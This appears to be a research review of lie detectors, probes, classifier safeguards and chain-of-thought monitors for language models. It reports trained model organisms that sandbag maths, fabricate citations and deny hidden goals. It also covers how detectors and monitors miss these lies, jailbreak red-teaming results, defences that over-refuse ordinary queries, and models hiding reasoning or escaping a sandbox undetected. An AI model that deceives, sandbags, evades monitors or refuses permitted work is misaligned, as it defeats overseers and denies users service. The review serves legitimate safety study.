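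Cooney and colleagues worked within this limit by training 13 organisms whose beliefs appear in their written reasoning, which many recent models produce before they answer. The organisms cover seven hidden behaviours on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One organism, for example, deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English, and another invents citations about AI safety. To make each organism, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), collected and lightly edited the model's responses, and trained the model to give them without the prompt.

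One model organism believes that its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine "allée" and cites the user's sex in its reasoning. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then replies that it has no information. The researchers discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

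The organisms had been trained on such reasoning, so they might have learned to recite it. The researchers therefore tested them on new questions where the belief would matter but was not mentioned. The organisms with a belief about the user's sex acted on it in 60% of cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is good evidence that the beliefs generalised beyond the training examples, though it does not prove that the model held the belief in every response labelled as a lie.

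### Prompted liars and trained liars

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The first was the Apollo probe. For the second, their own Did-You-Lie probe, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. For the third, they asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a response and fed a small classifier the model's log-probabilities for "yes" and "no". The fourth was a judge, another language model that read the reply and the written reasoning.

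They first tried the detectors on lies about trivia that 31 open-weight models were prompted to tell. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which ranged from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies left unflagged. Guessing gives 0.5. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. For the judge, part of the trend may come from whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning but also has one of the lowest capability ratings in the set.

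On the trained liars, the three detectors that use activations or log-probabilities did much worse. These are median scores:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

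The Apollo probe still scored lies above honest replies more often than chance, but its balanced accuracy fell to almost 0.5 because its threshold, set on replies to ordinary instructions, did not suit these conversations. Resetting the threshold might recover some accuracy, but in a real audit nobody knows which of the suspect model's denials are honest.

To test whether the training caused the low scores, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompt about the user's sex. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still performed at chance, so they fail on this kind of lie with or without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its lower score on the trained model.

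The judge, which reads the model's reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. This is partly because the researchers, when verifying beliefs, had discarded any lie that the reasoning did not reveal.

For each organism, the study tested accuracy and transfer on the same probe, which kept its weights and threshold when it moved from simple training lies to questions about the hidden behaviour. But the researchers trained new probes for every model, including every organism, so the falls in the table are measured across probes with different weights. They also did not train any organism against the detectors.

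### Weak and strong hopes

How much these results matter depends on what a lie detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful audit tool among many, even if they respond to misbehaviour in general rather than lying itself. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a particular goal. The case for the strong hope is that a model pursuing a dangerous plan over many conversations probably has to be aware of its goal, and evidence of that awareness would be more informative than a single suspicious act, which might have been a mistake.

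Suppose, as an invented example, that an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the model denies having one. A detector catches 35% of such lies and flags 5% of honest denials, for a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If it doesn't flag this denial, the probability of a hidden goal falls only to 0.65/(0.65 + 0.95), or about 41%. With a detector that correctly classifies 91% of lies and 91% of honest denials, the probability falls to 9%, still above the 5% that the 95% claim allows.

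Asking repeated questions would help less than this arithmetic implies, because a detector that misreads a model once may well misread it every time. Cooney and colleagues conclude that today's detectors fall far short of the strong hope but could still fulfil the weak one.

### Probes trained on many kinds of falsehood

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, most of them at the research organization FAR.AI, reported much better results in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a falsehood. What is true in each conversation can be determined from the text itself or from common knowledge, as when an assistant misreports the output of a tool. The labels therefore don't depend on the beliefs of a particular model, so they are much easier to collect in large numbers.

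The comparison covered four probe designs. The simplest averages the outputs of linear probes at six layers. The two most elaborate read every token of the last exchange at all six layers. One of these, EFC, uses the average activations and how they vary together across tokens. It has about 3 million parameters on the largest Qwen model tested.

The main tests used AI agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to also do something else. After each action, the researchers appended a question about hidden or unrequested actions, supplied the answers "Yes." and "No." in turn, and compared the probe's scores for the two. Competing text monitors read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The table gives results on BashArena, a collection of tasks for agents with wide control over a computer system. Each figure is the share of steps caught, from the first hidden action onwards,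 at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent monitoring itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | No usable threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

On the Qwen agent, the probe and the Haiku monitor had nearly the same AUROC (0.980 and 0.976), but the probe caught twice as many of these steps.

Results varied more on SHADE-Arena, a different set of agent tasks. The EFC probe caught 73% of the steps on Qwen but only 29% on Nemotron-3 Ultra, where the simple linear design led with 46%. On Kimi K3, the linear design caught 16% and EFC caught 64.5%, slightly less than the 65.1% caught by a monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The best probe design varied by agent, but on each agent it beat most text monitors.

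Each figure for the EFC probe comes from one set of weights and measures both accuracy at a low false-positive rate and transfer from conversations to agents' actions. The 1% false-positive rate is less certain, because the researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives. They also compared three follow-up questions on the test episodes and used the most specific one for BashArena, where it mostly improved the results.

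The 1% false-alarm rate applies to individual steps, and episodes with the Qwen agent averaged about 66 steps. If false alarms were independent, almost half (1 − 0.99⁶⁶) of honest episodes of that length would raise at least one. Alarms probably cluster, which would lower this share, but Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in deployment. The probes have few parameters and need far less computation than a text monitor, though the agent's model has to process the added question and answer after every step.

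The team also tested seven of the UK institute's organisms. Its most elaborate design, the axial probe, reached a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The comparison is approximate because the 0.75 figure covers organisms on both versions of Qwen, while the 0.94 figure covers only those on the later version. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute between about half and all of the gap to the axial probe's design.

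The 0.94 was for a probe that could read activations from the model's written reasoning. In the main test, the researchers removed the reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and added an eighth organism of their own. The median AUROC was 0.91. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probes caught a median of 40% of lies, with a range of 5% to 94%. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers did almost as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and 39% of lies caught. Broad training data have thus made the weak hope more credible, but these results cannot support the strong hope because the probes still miss most lies from a typical organism.

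### Lies and honest denials in the same words

The eighth organism steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and behaves normally with users of a free service. It denies having this goal when either group asks about it. At the same threshold, the axial probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. This is strong evidence that the probe was responding to more than the wording. An audit may therefore miss a goal that the model is not pursuing during the questioning.

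The probe caught the maths organism only 5% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.63. When the conversation already included an example of the organism answering a maths question badly, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed that it had the goal. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism, which gives their explanation some support. But if every miss can count as evidence that the model wasn't lying, no test can show that the probe failed. Researchers need to decide which denials are lies before they see the probe's scores.

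A lie detector can succeed by recognizing a phrase if the test doesn't control for wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined a part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies, in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On Llama 3.3 70B, checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

The researchers therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." They had built several directions by asking models to play honest and deceptive characters. On Llama and Qwen, the main ones did no better on these replies than random directions could. The researchers built another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded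 honest replies clearly on two models, narrowly on a third and not at all on a fourth.

The researchers also tested six detectors on each benchmark dataset, with thresholds set to allow false alarms on 1% of the dataset's honest replies. None caught half of the lies on any of the four models. The researchers rebuilt the directions for each model, so these results concern transfer between kinds of lie, not between models.

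### One probe for every lie, or one for each kind

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a universal lie detector is the wrong goal. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. They then wrote instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and dishonesty under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

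The Apollo probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 with its original instructions. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one dataset, in which models lie under pressure, the probe with the original instructions scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations decide which kinds of deception concern them and choose probes to match.

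The scores of 0.689 and 0.721 each come from one probe tested on all ten datasets. The 0.797 combines the scores of the best probe for each dataset, chosen after the researchers had seen the results on that dataset, and no single probe achieved it. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that a probe matched to the kind of deception often beats the original when that kind is known in advance, but an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal may not know what kind to expect.

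The FIBS results also weaken the case against a general detector. Natarajan and colleagues used single-layer linear probes trained on about 200 simple facts, so their results show the limits of small probes with narrow training data. But more varied training data does not always help small probes. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on the more varied data from this work, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on another.

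Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured accuracy and transfer on the same fitted probes. They trained the probes on lies that four open-weight models told when instructed to. They varied the number of training examples and how much of the model each probe could access, from the reply's text alone to the hidden layers.

On familiar lies, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by an average of 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer, 100 training examples gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 from 3,000 examples without hidden layers.

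The researchers then tested the probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training data made transfer slightly worse on average whenever the probe could read hidden layers. When models under pressure chose a false answer to a hazardous question, probes did best with access to only the text and log-probabilities, and adding hidden layers lowered their scores. Goyal and colleagues think the extra information may let a probe specialize in the lies it was trained on, perhaps by picking up traces of the instruction to deceive.

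Poor labels may account for part of the decline. Cooney and colleagues used a second model to check the benchmark's Llama 3.3 70B answers to these hazardous questions. The second model's judgments differed from 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect detector would still have an AUROC of about 0.77. Goyal and colleagues' probe scored 0.49 on this kind of lie, so bad labels alone are unlikely to explain the failure.

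### A new model and new data at once

All these lie detectors were trained afresh for each model. Ideally, an organization that replaces its model could keep its probe, even if the new model also handles different material. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, October 2026) tested changing both the model and the material. Its tasks were trivia, unsafe content and mathematics, so the results bear on lying only by analogy.

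Their method replaces raw activations with comparisons to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Every model processes the same 300 or 600 anchors. For a new input, the method joins the activations from all layers into one long list u and measures its angle to the corresponding list v for each anchor:

angle(u, v) = arccos[(u · v) / (|u| |v|)]

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. Suppose an input and an anchor produce (1, 0) and (1, 1) in one toy model, and (0, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 3) in another. The lists differ in their values and number of entries, but the angle is 45° in both models. A probe trained on these angles can therefore be applied to any model that has processed the anchors. Ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B performed at chance, even though the two models have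 the same width and number of layers.

Bakker and Louizos trained each probe on one model, froze it and applied it to another. They used labelled data from other models to choose which probe to transfer, but no labels from the new model. The table gives AUROCs for detecting unsafe content on two public datasets. In the last column, the probe was trained on the other dataset as well as on another model.

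| Test dataset | Same model and dataset | New model | New model and new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.796 |

On Toxic-chat, the probe's score fell four points when the model changed and 22 points when both the model and the training data changed. Someone who saw only the first result would have greatly overestimated the probe's performance under both changes.

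Probes transferred better on other tasks when both the model and the data changed. On trivia, the average AUROC was 0.861. Probes that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem reached 0.705 on a new model and an easier set of problems, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary probe tested on new problems with the same model. These scores measure how well the probes rank examples, and Bakker and Louizos report larger losses when they fix the false-positive rate at 10%.

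Some transfers failed completely. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the maths probe had an AUROC of 0.524, close to guessing, even when the dataset stayed the same. A probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.785, so the activations contained information that the frozen probe missed.

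## Robustness, refusals and cost in text monitors

An operator can keep the same text monitor after replacing the model it protects. But text monitors need far more computation than probes, and one strict enough to stop most jailbreaks may also refuse many harmless requests. Anthropic has published two papers, a year apart, on its text monitors' robustness, refusals and use of computation. The evidence on these properties came from different systems in the first paper, while researchers measured all three on one system in the second.

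### Three systems in one paper

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. They used language models to write training examples from these rules, then fine-tuned two classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model generates it and can stop the reply at any token.

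To test robustness, they invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question on a subject. The ten forbidden questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but nine reports did so for more than six questions.

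This early version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers had prioritized robustness when choosing its design and thresholds, and they describe its refusal rates as impractically high. The high refusal rate also makes the robustness result difficult to apply to a usable product, since a monitor that refused everything would withstand any attack.

Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers on a smaller model. They trained one set of these classifiers on new rules that covered only chemical weapons. This set raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computation. In an automated test, the model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them, but the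 participants in the bounty programme never attacked this version.

The researchers also applied the improved method to the original, broader rules, which gave a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. When they replayed a sample of the human red-teaming prompts, fewer attacks succeeded than against the early version. This is encouraging, but the participants had written those prompts to defeat the early version and had no chance to adapt to the new one.

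| | Early version | Improved method, original rules | Improved method, chemical-weapons rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness test | Thousands of hours of human red-teaming | Replayed prompts from that red-teaming | Automated attacks |
| Effect on real traffic | About 44% refused | About 1.74% false positives | 0.38 points more refusals |

Sharma and colleagues disclose all of this in the paper. In the abstract, they attribute the red-teaming result to an "early" system and the automated results to "enhanced" classifiers, but they leave out the 44% refusal rate and the change of rules. The enhanced classifiers refused 0.38% more requests and used 23.7% more computation. The system that people attacked for 3,000 hours had a refusal rate more than 100 times as high as 0.38%, and even the improved method had a false-positive rate more than four times that figure when it enforced the rules used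 in the red-teaming. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the system that withstood the attacks also had the enhanced classifiers' refusal and computation figures.

The red-teaming also showed why the definition of a configuration should include the serving set-up. A software error let up to 128 tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the reply, which at first made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had worked as intended, so a test of them alone would have missed the error.

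### How a cascade saves computation

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers in five sizes and found that larger ones were consistently more robust, but larger classifiers also cost more to run. A cascade eases this conflict by using the expensive classifier on only part of the traffic.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful. Its large classifier costs 100 units of computation per conversation. Used on everything, it would catch 95 harmful conversations and flag 1,000 harmless ones, at a cost of 100 million units. The operator adds a small classifier that costs one unit per conversation, and the cascade works as follows:

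1. The small classifier scores all million conversations, which costs 1 million units.
2. It passes on the 50,000 with the highest scores, including 98 of the harmful ones.
3. The large classifier reads only those 50,000, which costs 5 million units. It flags 93 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones.

The cascade uses 6 million units of computation, 94% less than running the large classifier on every conversation. It also halves false alarms, because both classifiers must now flag a harmless conversation to cause one. But it misses seven harmful conversations instead of five, since the large classifier doesn't check those that the small one lets through. The small classifier can therefore raise many false alarms, which only add computation, but any harmful conversation it misses goes undetected.

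The average cost per conversation is

c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and f is the share of conversations passed on. In the example, this is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units. The share f depends on the traffic as well as on the classifiers. If a chemical company bought the service and 40% of its conversations looked suspicious, the average cost would rise to 41 units with no change to the system. A cost figure for a cascade therefore applies only to traffic like that on which someone measured it.

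Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which the first classifier used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The cascade therefore needed 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 43%, of the computation required to run the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounted for 77% of that. The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than their earlier single classifier. But switching to a newer second classifier would by itself have reduced computation threefold, which means that much of the saving did not come from the cascade.

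Kramár and colleagues combined their selected Gemini probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows prompts that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those that score at or above the upper one. Flash classifies only the prompts in between. In Anthropic's cascades, by contrast, the first stage never refuses anything by itself.

A cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had the lowest weighted test error, below the probe's 2.64% and Flash's 2.04%. Another setting used about a fiftieth of the computation of Flash alone and still had a lower error. Sending more cases to Flash eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was more accurate than Flash on prompts to which the probe gave extreme scores.

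The error bars overlap at most settings, so the advantage over Flash is uncertain. The researchers also plotted the results for different thresholds on the test data, which may make the best setting look slightly better than it is, though they argue that varying a single parameter does no harm. A lower average also doesn't show whether the cascade corrects the probe's weaknesses. For example, the probe misses many rewritten attacks, and Flash can catch them only if their scores fall between the two thresholds.

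### Four systems compared on three properties

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of Constitutional Classifiers. The first was their own implementation of the 2025 design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies. The second was a single exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the prompt, and the third was the two-stage cascade.

In the final system, a linear probe reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a text classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The table gives the results for all four systems, and lower is better in every column.

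| System | Computation relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The last row provides evidence that the 2025 paper lacked, because it covers robustness, refusals and computation in the same system. People attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours, and the researchers measured its refusals and computation on a month of real traffic. The attackers found no universal jailbreak that produced answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. A monitor can therefore combine considerable robustness with few refusals and little computation, at least on the subject of these weapons.

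The computation column shows percentages of the old safeguard's computation, not the protected model's. If the old safeguard added about 24% to the model's computation, as the 2025 version did, the final system would add less than 1%.

The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refuse fewer requests than the final system. The cascade also beats the exchange classifier and the old design on all three measures, so an operator who cares only about these measures has no reason to choose either of those two. The cascade and the final system form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one property without getting worse on another. An operator who could accept refusals of at most 0.04% would have to choose the cascade, which refuses about 140 fewer requests per million than the final system but uses about eight times as much computation.

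These refusal rates include correct refusals of harmful requests, so they are not false-positive rates. They are also averages over all users. In a separate comparison, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than text classifiers did, so a biologist might encounter far more refusals than the average suggests.

The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own implementation of the old design. This is the closest comparison in their paper. They also describe the 0.05% as much lower than the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which would be a reduction of nearly 90%, but the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on a version with different rules.

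### How much the vulnerability counts can show

The vulnerability rates look precise, but they rest on very few events, since the participants found only 21 high-risk vulnerabilities across all four systems.

When events are rare and independent, the number observed follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is μ, the probability of observing exactly k is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!. We can use this formula to work out which underlying rates could plausibly have produced the single vulnerability in the final system.

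For the upper limit, we look for the μ at which seeing one vulnerability or none would have a probability of only 2.5%:

e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57

For the lower limit, we look for the μ at which seeing at least one would have that probability:

1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.025

Dividing both by 198, since there were about 198,000 attempts, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand. The same method gives intervals for the other systems:

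| System | Protected model | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | 95% interval per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The final system's interval includes the old design's observed rate of 0.0187. If the two systems were equally easy to break, and their 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among the attempts, the final system would have at most one about 15% of the time. The data therefore favour the final system but do not establish that it is more robust. Its interval would have excluded 0.0187 if participants had made about 300,000 attempts and still found only one vulnerability.

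The evidence that the newer designs improved on the old one is somewhat better when they are grouped together. As a group, they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the vulnerability rate had not changed. But this grouping is easy to choose after seeing the results. The calculations also treat every attempt as independent, although one person may submit thousands of similar attempts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

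The systems also faced different tests. They protected three different models, as the table shows, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. They also changed the bounty programme before testing the last two systems, raising the maximum reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions, and giving participants practice questions with grading criteria. They paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions.

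Some of these changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, and others could have lowered the measured rate. For example, participants no longer spent credits on their attempts, so they may have made more casual ones. That would reduce the number of vulnerabilities per thousand even if the system were no harder to break. Separating these effects from the effect of the new classifiers would require testing an old and a new system under the same conditions.

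The result also depends on who takes part. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had similar results with other developers' systems. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, but the time red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

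The three columns of the comparison are therefore not equally reliable. The saving in computation is so large that small measurement errors would not change the conclusion. The refusal rates come from real traffic, though from different periods and models. The robustness ranking is the least certain, and the data do not rule out that the final system is somewhat easier to break than the old one.

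### Eleven defences on the same models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues made a broader comparison in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (July 2026), testing eleven published defences on six small open models. They measured how often a protected model answered unsafe prompts, refused safe ones and solved ordinary tasks correctly, and how many extra tokens each defence used. Because they applied the same tests to each defence, readers can look for one that does well on every measure.

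Four of the defences show how different the results can be. PPL rejects prompts with high perplexity, which means text that a language model finds hard to predict. LlamaGuard is a separate model that checks the reply. Self-Defend examines the intention behind a request before the model answers it. SmoothLLM runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt. These are the results on Llama 3.1 8B:

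| Defence | Unsafe prompts answered | Ordinary queries refused | Accuracy, school maths | Accuracy, health questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 1.6% | 81% | 53% |
| PPL | 7.0% | 42.9% | 81% | 53% |
| LlamaGuard | 6.0% | 2.8% | 81% | 15% |
| Self-Defend | 1.5% | 4.4% | 81% | 14% |
| SmoothLLM | 7.0% | 1.6% | 55% | 51% |

Self-Defend blocked most of the unsafe prompts that the unprotected model answered without affecting the maths score, but accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 14%. Two other defences also reduced the share of unsafe prompts answered to below 5%, and accuracy on health questions with them was 15% and 18%. None of the eleven defences combined a large safety gain on this model with normal performance on health questions. SmoothLLM also increased delay and energy use by more than 400%.

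Results for the same defence varied greatly between models. With Self-Defend, Mistral 7B answered only 1% of unsafe prompts, but it refused 67.7% of ordinary queries and its maths accuracy fell from 55% to 1%. A developer who chose Self-Defend for Mistral because of its maths score with Llama would have made a serious mistake.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the rule-based defence PPL refused between 42.9% and 44.9% of ordinary queries on the six models. On Llama, it reduced the share of unsafe prompts answered by half a percentage point, which is one prompt if the test contained about 200, as the published percentages imply. These results are strong evidence against the paper's advice that rule-based defences such as PPL are often "the safest default" for general-purpose assistants. Zhang and colleagues based that advice on PPL's low overhead and on its preserving accuracy in their tests.

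A filter can refuse more than two in five ordinary queries without changing test scores, probably because the tests use different inputs. Exam questions are polished text that a language model can predict fairly well, while real users write short, irregular messages. An operator who saw only the accuracy and cost results would not know about the refusals.

Zhang and colleagues also measured safety with direct unsafe prompts, although most of these defences exist to stop jailbreaks, so PPL and SmoothLLM may be more useful than the table suggests. The paper recommends SmoothLLM where attackers are determined, but this relies on robustness results from other studies, which may have used different models and settings. The full set of properties has therefore still not been measured in one test.

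### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A monitor can also read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and may notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this approach promising but imperfect, warned that it might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

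Such a monitor can be less accurate on the next model than on the one it was tested on, even with the same weights and threshold, if the next model puts less useful information into its reasoning. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful plans that appear in the reasoning and 40% of those it has to infer from the model's actions. If 95% of plans appear in the reasoning, it catches 87.5% overall. If a later model writes out only 60% of its plans, the unchanged monitor catches 70%.

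*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, one of which is that the monitor catches the harm. A better monitor can make that condition more likely to hold, but it cannot fix a failure in another, such as reasoning that omits the plan. If each condition holds in 95% of cases, all five are guaranteed to hold together in only 75%, because each may fail in different cases.

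Researchers therefore track two abilities that could weaken the chain as models improve. One is solving hard problems without writing any reasoning, which may leave a monitor with nothing to read. The other is controlling what the reasoning contains, for example by leaving out a topic on request.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that both abilities are increasing. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

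Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). The hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests could solve this way would take the student about six minutes. That is nearly a sevenfold increase, though the times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of other tasks.

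Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI's researchers told them to, though this remained difficult to sustain over tens of thousands of words. As ifeng notes, this finding applies only to tests with explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI also found that recent models told to break out of a simulated restricted environment more often went undetected by a monitor that saw only their actions.

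OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines what makes models better at reasoning without writing and at controlling their written reasoning. Models became better at reasoning without writing when their base models had lower perplexity, meaning that they predicted text more accurately after the first stage of training. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could improve a model's control over its written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

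The first of these results is particularly important for forecasts because that first stage of training is meant to make models predict text well. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning. If this relationship continues, developers will unintentionally weaken the monitor's source of information by making better models.

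OpenAI had been more optimistic in March, when its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over their written reasoning and presented this as reassuring for monitoring. The March and November findings can both be correct, because an ability can be low and still be rising. But the reassurance applied to the models available then, and the November work gives reasons not to extend it to later models.

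By September, Constantin (2026) had reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that had asked developers to report such changes.

### What the two proxies leave uncertain

Neither ability directly measures how many harmful actions a monitor catches, and Wang and colleagues call them imperfect proxies. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tests one of these proxies on 12 models. It compares how well each model followed instructions about its reasoning with how well a monitor could use that reasoning to predict facts about the model's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The correlation between the two depended on the instruction and on what the monitor had to predict.

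A model's skill at controlling its reasoning therefore may not indicate how easy the model is to monitor on a particular task. With only 12 models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.59 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring can fail even when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task. The paper distinguishes between monitoring for the steps a model took and monitoring for what influenced its answer. A model may write down a calculation it needs without mentioning why it chose one answer over another. A monitor's accuracy in recognizing the calculation is then weak evidence that it can find the motive.

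The decline may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The reward does not involve a monitor, which reduces the risk of teaching the model to tailor its reasoning to one. The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative, and monitoring improved in all three. The extra training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

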